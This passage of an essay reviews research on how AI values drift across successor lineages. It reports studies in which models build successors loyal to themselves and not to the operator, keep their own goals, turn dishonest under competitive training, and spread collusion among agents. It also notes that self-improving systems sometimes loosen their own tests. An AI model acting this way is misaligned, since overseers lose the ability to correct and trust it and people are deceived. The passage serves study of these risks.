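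In one hypothetical scenario, a model has built a more capable successor for an operator and decides whom the successor will follow. The unmodified models chose the operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their goal, their preferences or their model family did so 41% to 46% of the time. In most of the other cases, they made the successor a continuation of themselves.

When asked about a successor whose design would be permanent, with no backup of the current model, even the unmodified models gave the successor their own preferences in about 98% of answers. This fits Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. Versions that identified with their goal were also willing to be replaced if the goal survived. They accepted a shutdown in favour of an identical system 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the unmodified models.

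But these were multiple-choice answers about made-up situations. They are some evidence that such a motive can appear in current models, and that a few statements about identity can change how a model acts on it. Salib expects the hard part to be carrying out the choice, and the answers give no evidence that a model could do that.

### Training models to win

There is less evidence about competition. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured how honest the results were:

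| Contest | Gain from training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The messages that audiences preferred were more often dishonest, so training made the models more dishonest. The figures are relative, so even the largest could represent a fairly small number of posts if disinformation was rare to begin with.

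This is the clearest case here of competition pushing a value in one direction. But El and Zou compared models before and after training and did not follow a lineage, so it is unclear whether dishonesty would keep increasing over generations or stop once audiences learned to distrust the messages.

Han and colleagues studied how rule-breaking spreads when agents can see what works for others. Eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's money grew by 20%. Otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. When success required four colluders, training against collusion at first cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the training method.

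What happened next depended on how many colluders it took to succeed. When two or four were enough, collusion rose from round to round and wore away the effect of the training. When it took six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. Agents with the same training went in opposite directions because the rewards were different. This supports the point about dog breeding, that what selection produces depends on what gets rewarded. (It's less clear that the agents knew they were breaking a rule. In one run that the paper follows in detail, they were deciding whether to share information or keep it.)

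Experience with rivals doesn't always undo what a model has learned. In a bargaining game from the same paper, each agent had to push a number up or down according to its role. Models without special training abandoned their roles more and more often over six rounds, but a model trained to keep to its role rarely did.

### Measuring drift

When an AI's values change, researchers need to know whether its builder proposed bad successors or somebody chose the worst of a decent set. Gong and colleagues suggest a measure that separates these. Let *qₖ* be the share of proposals that are of type *k*, *pₖ* the share of that type after selection, and *rₖ* its measured risk. The effect of selection on risk is then

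Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ.

Suppose a builder proposes two successors, one that acts harmfully in 10% of tests and one that does so in 30%. If the second always wins because it is better at its job, selection raises the rate of harmful action by ten percentage points, from the average of 20% to 30%. This increase is the covariance term of the Price equation for a single round, with the rate of harmful action measured in place of a value. To calculate this effect, developers have to keep and test the successors they rejected.

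The measure also requires a test that doesn't change. Self-improving systems sometimes revise their own tests, and a more lenient test makes an unchanged model look safer. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring every version with the same outside test and running a copy of the system with some kind of updating switched off. If the two systems are otherwise kept under the same conditions, any difference between them points to the updates as the cause.

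Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, offer a single number called the Goal Drift Index. It combines four kinds of change in a system's answers:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × overall distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

The index compares each version with the first rather than the previous one. In a trial, a model with 8 billion parameters revised its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times each. Its scores improved by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm level of 0.44.

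The trial is weak evidence that the method preserves values. The model itself never changed, but only received new prompts asking for better answers. Sahoo and colleagues report no run without the safeguards, and they give both 27.5% and 91.5% as the share of tasks on which the answers settled. The index also measures changes in text rather than in values. Adding "not" to "this drug is safe" hardly changes its structure or vocabulary, and repairing a broken program may change nearly every line.

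A more direct check in the same study worked better. It tested each answer against explicit rules, such as a ban on making things up, and found 170 violations on the truthfulness tasks, even though the average index for those tasks stayed below the alarm level. More than half of the violations were fabrications.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests the whole argument for value erosion. The longest lineages last about 20 rounds, whereas the models of AI descent run for hundreds or thousands of generations. The lineages don't compete with each other for resources, and no AI in these studies designs a successor while trying to preserve its own goals, which is what the argument is mainly about.

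A better experiment would give several lineages the same goal and let each AI design the next. Some lineages would compete for computing power, and others would get a fixed amount however well they did. If the goal faded equally fast in both groups, competition would not be the cause. If it faded only among the competitors, the researchers could give some of them a stored copy of their lineage's first AI and see whether the goal lasted longer.

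Researchers would also have to keep watching after the competition ended, to tell an AI that no longer values libraries from one that was putting off building them until then. Small versions of such an experiment need not be expensive. Vo and colleagues ran all of theirs on a single rented graphics processor. But a model of that size can't seriously design its own successor, and the experiment would be most dangerous with the models that may soon be able to.
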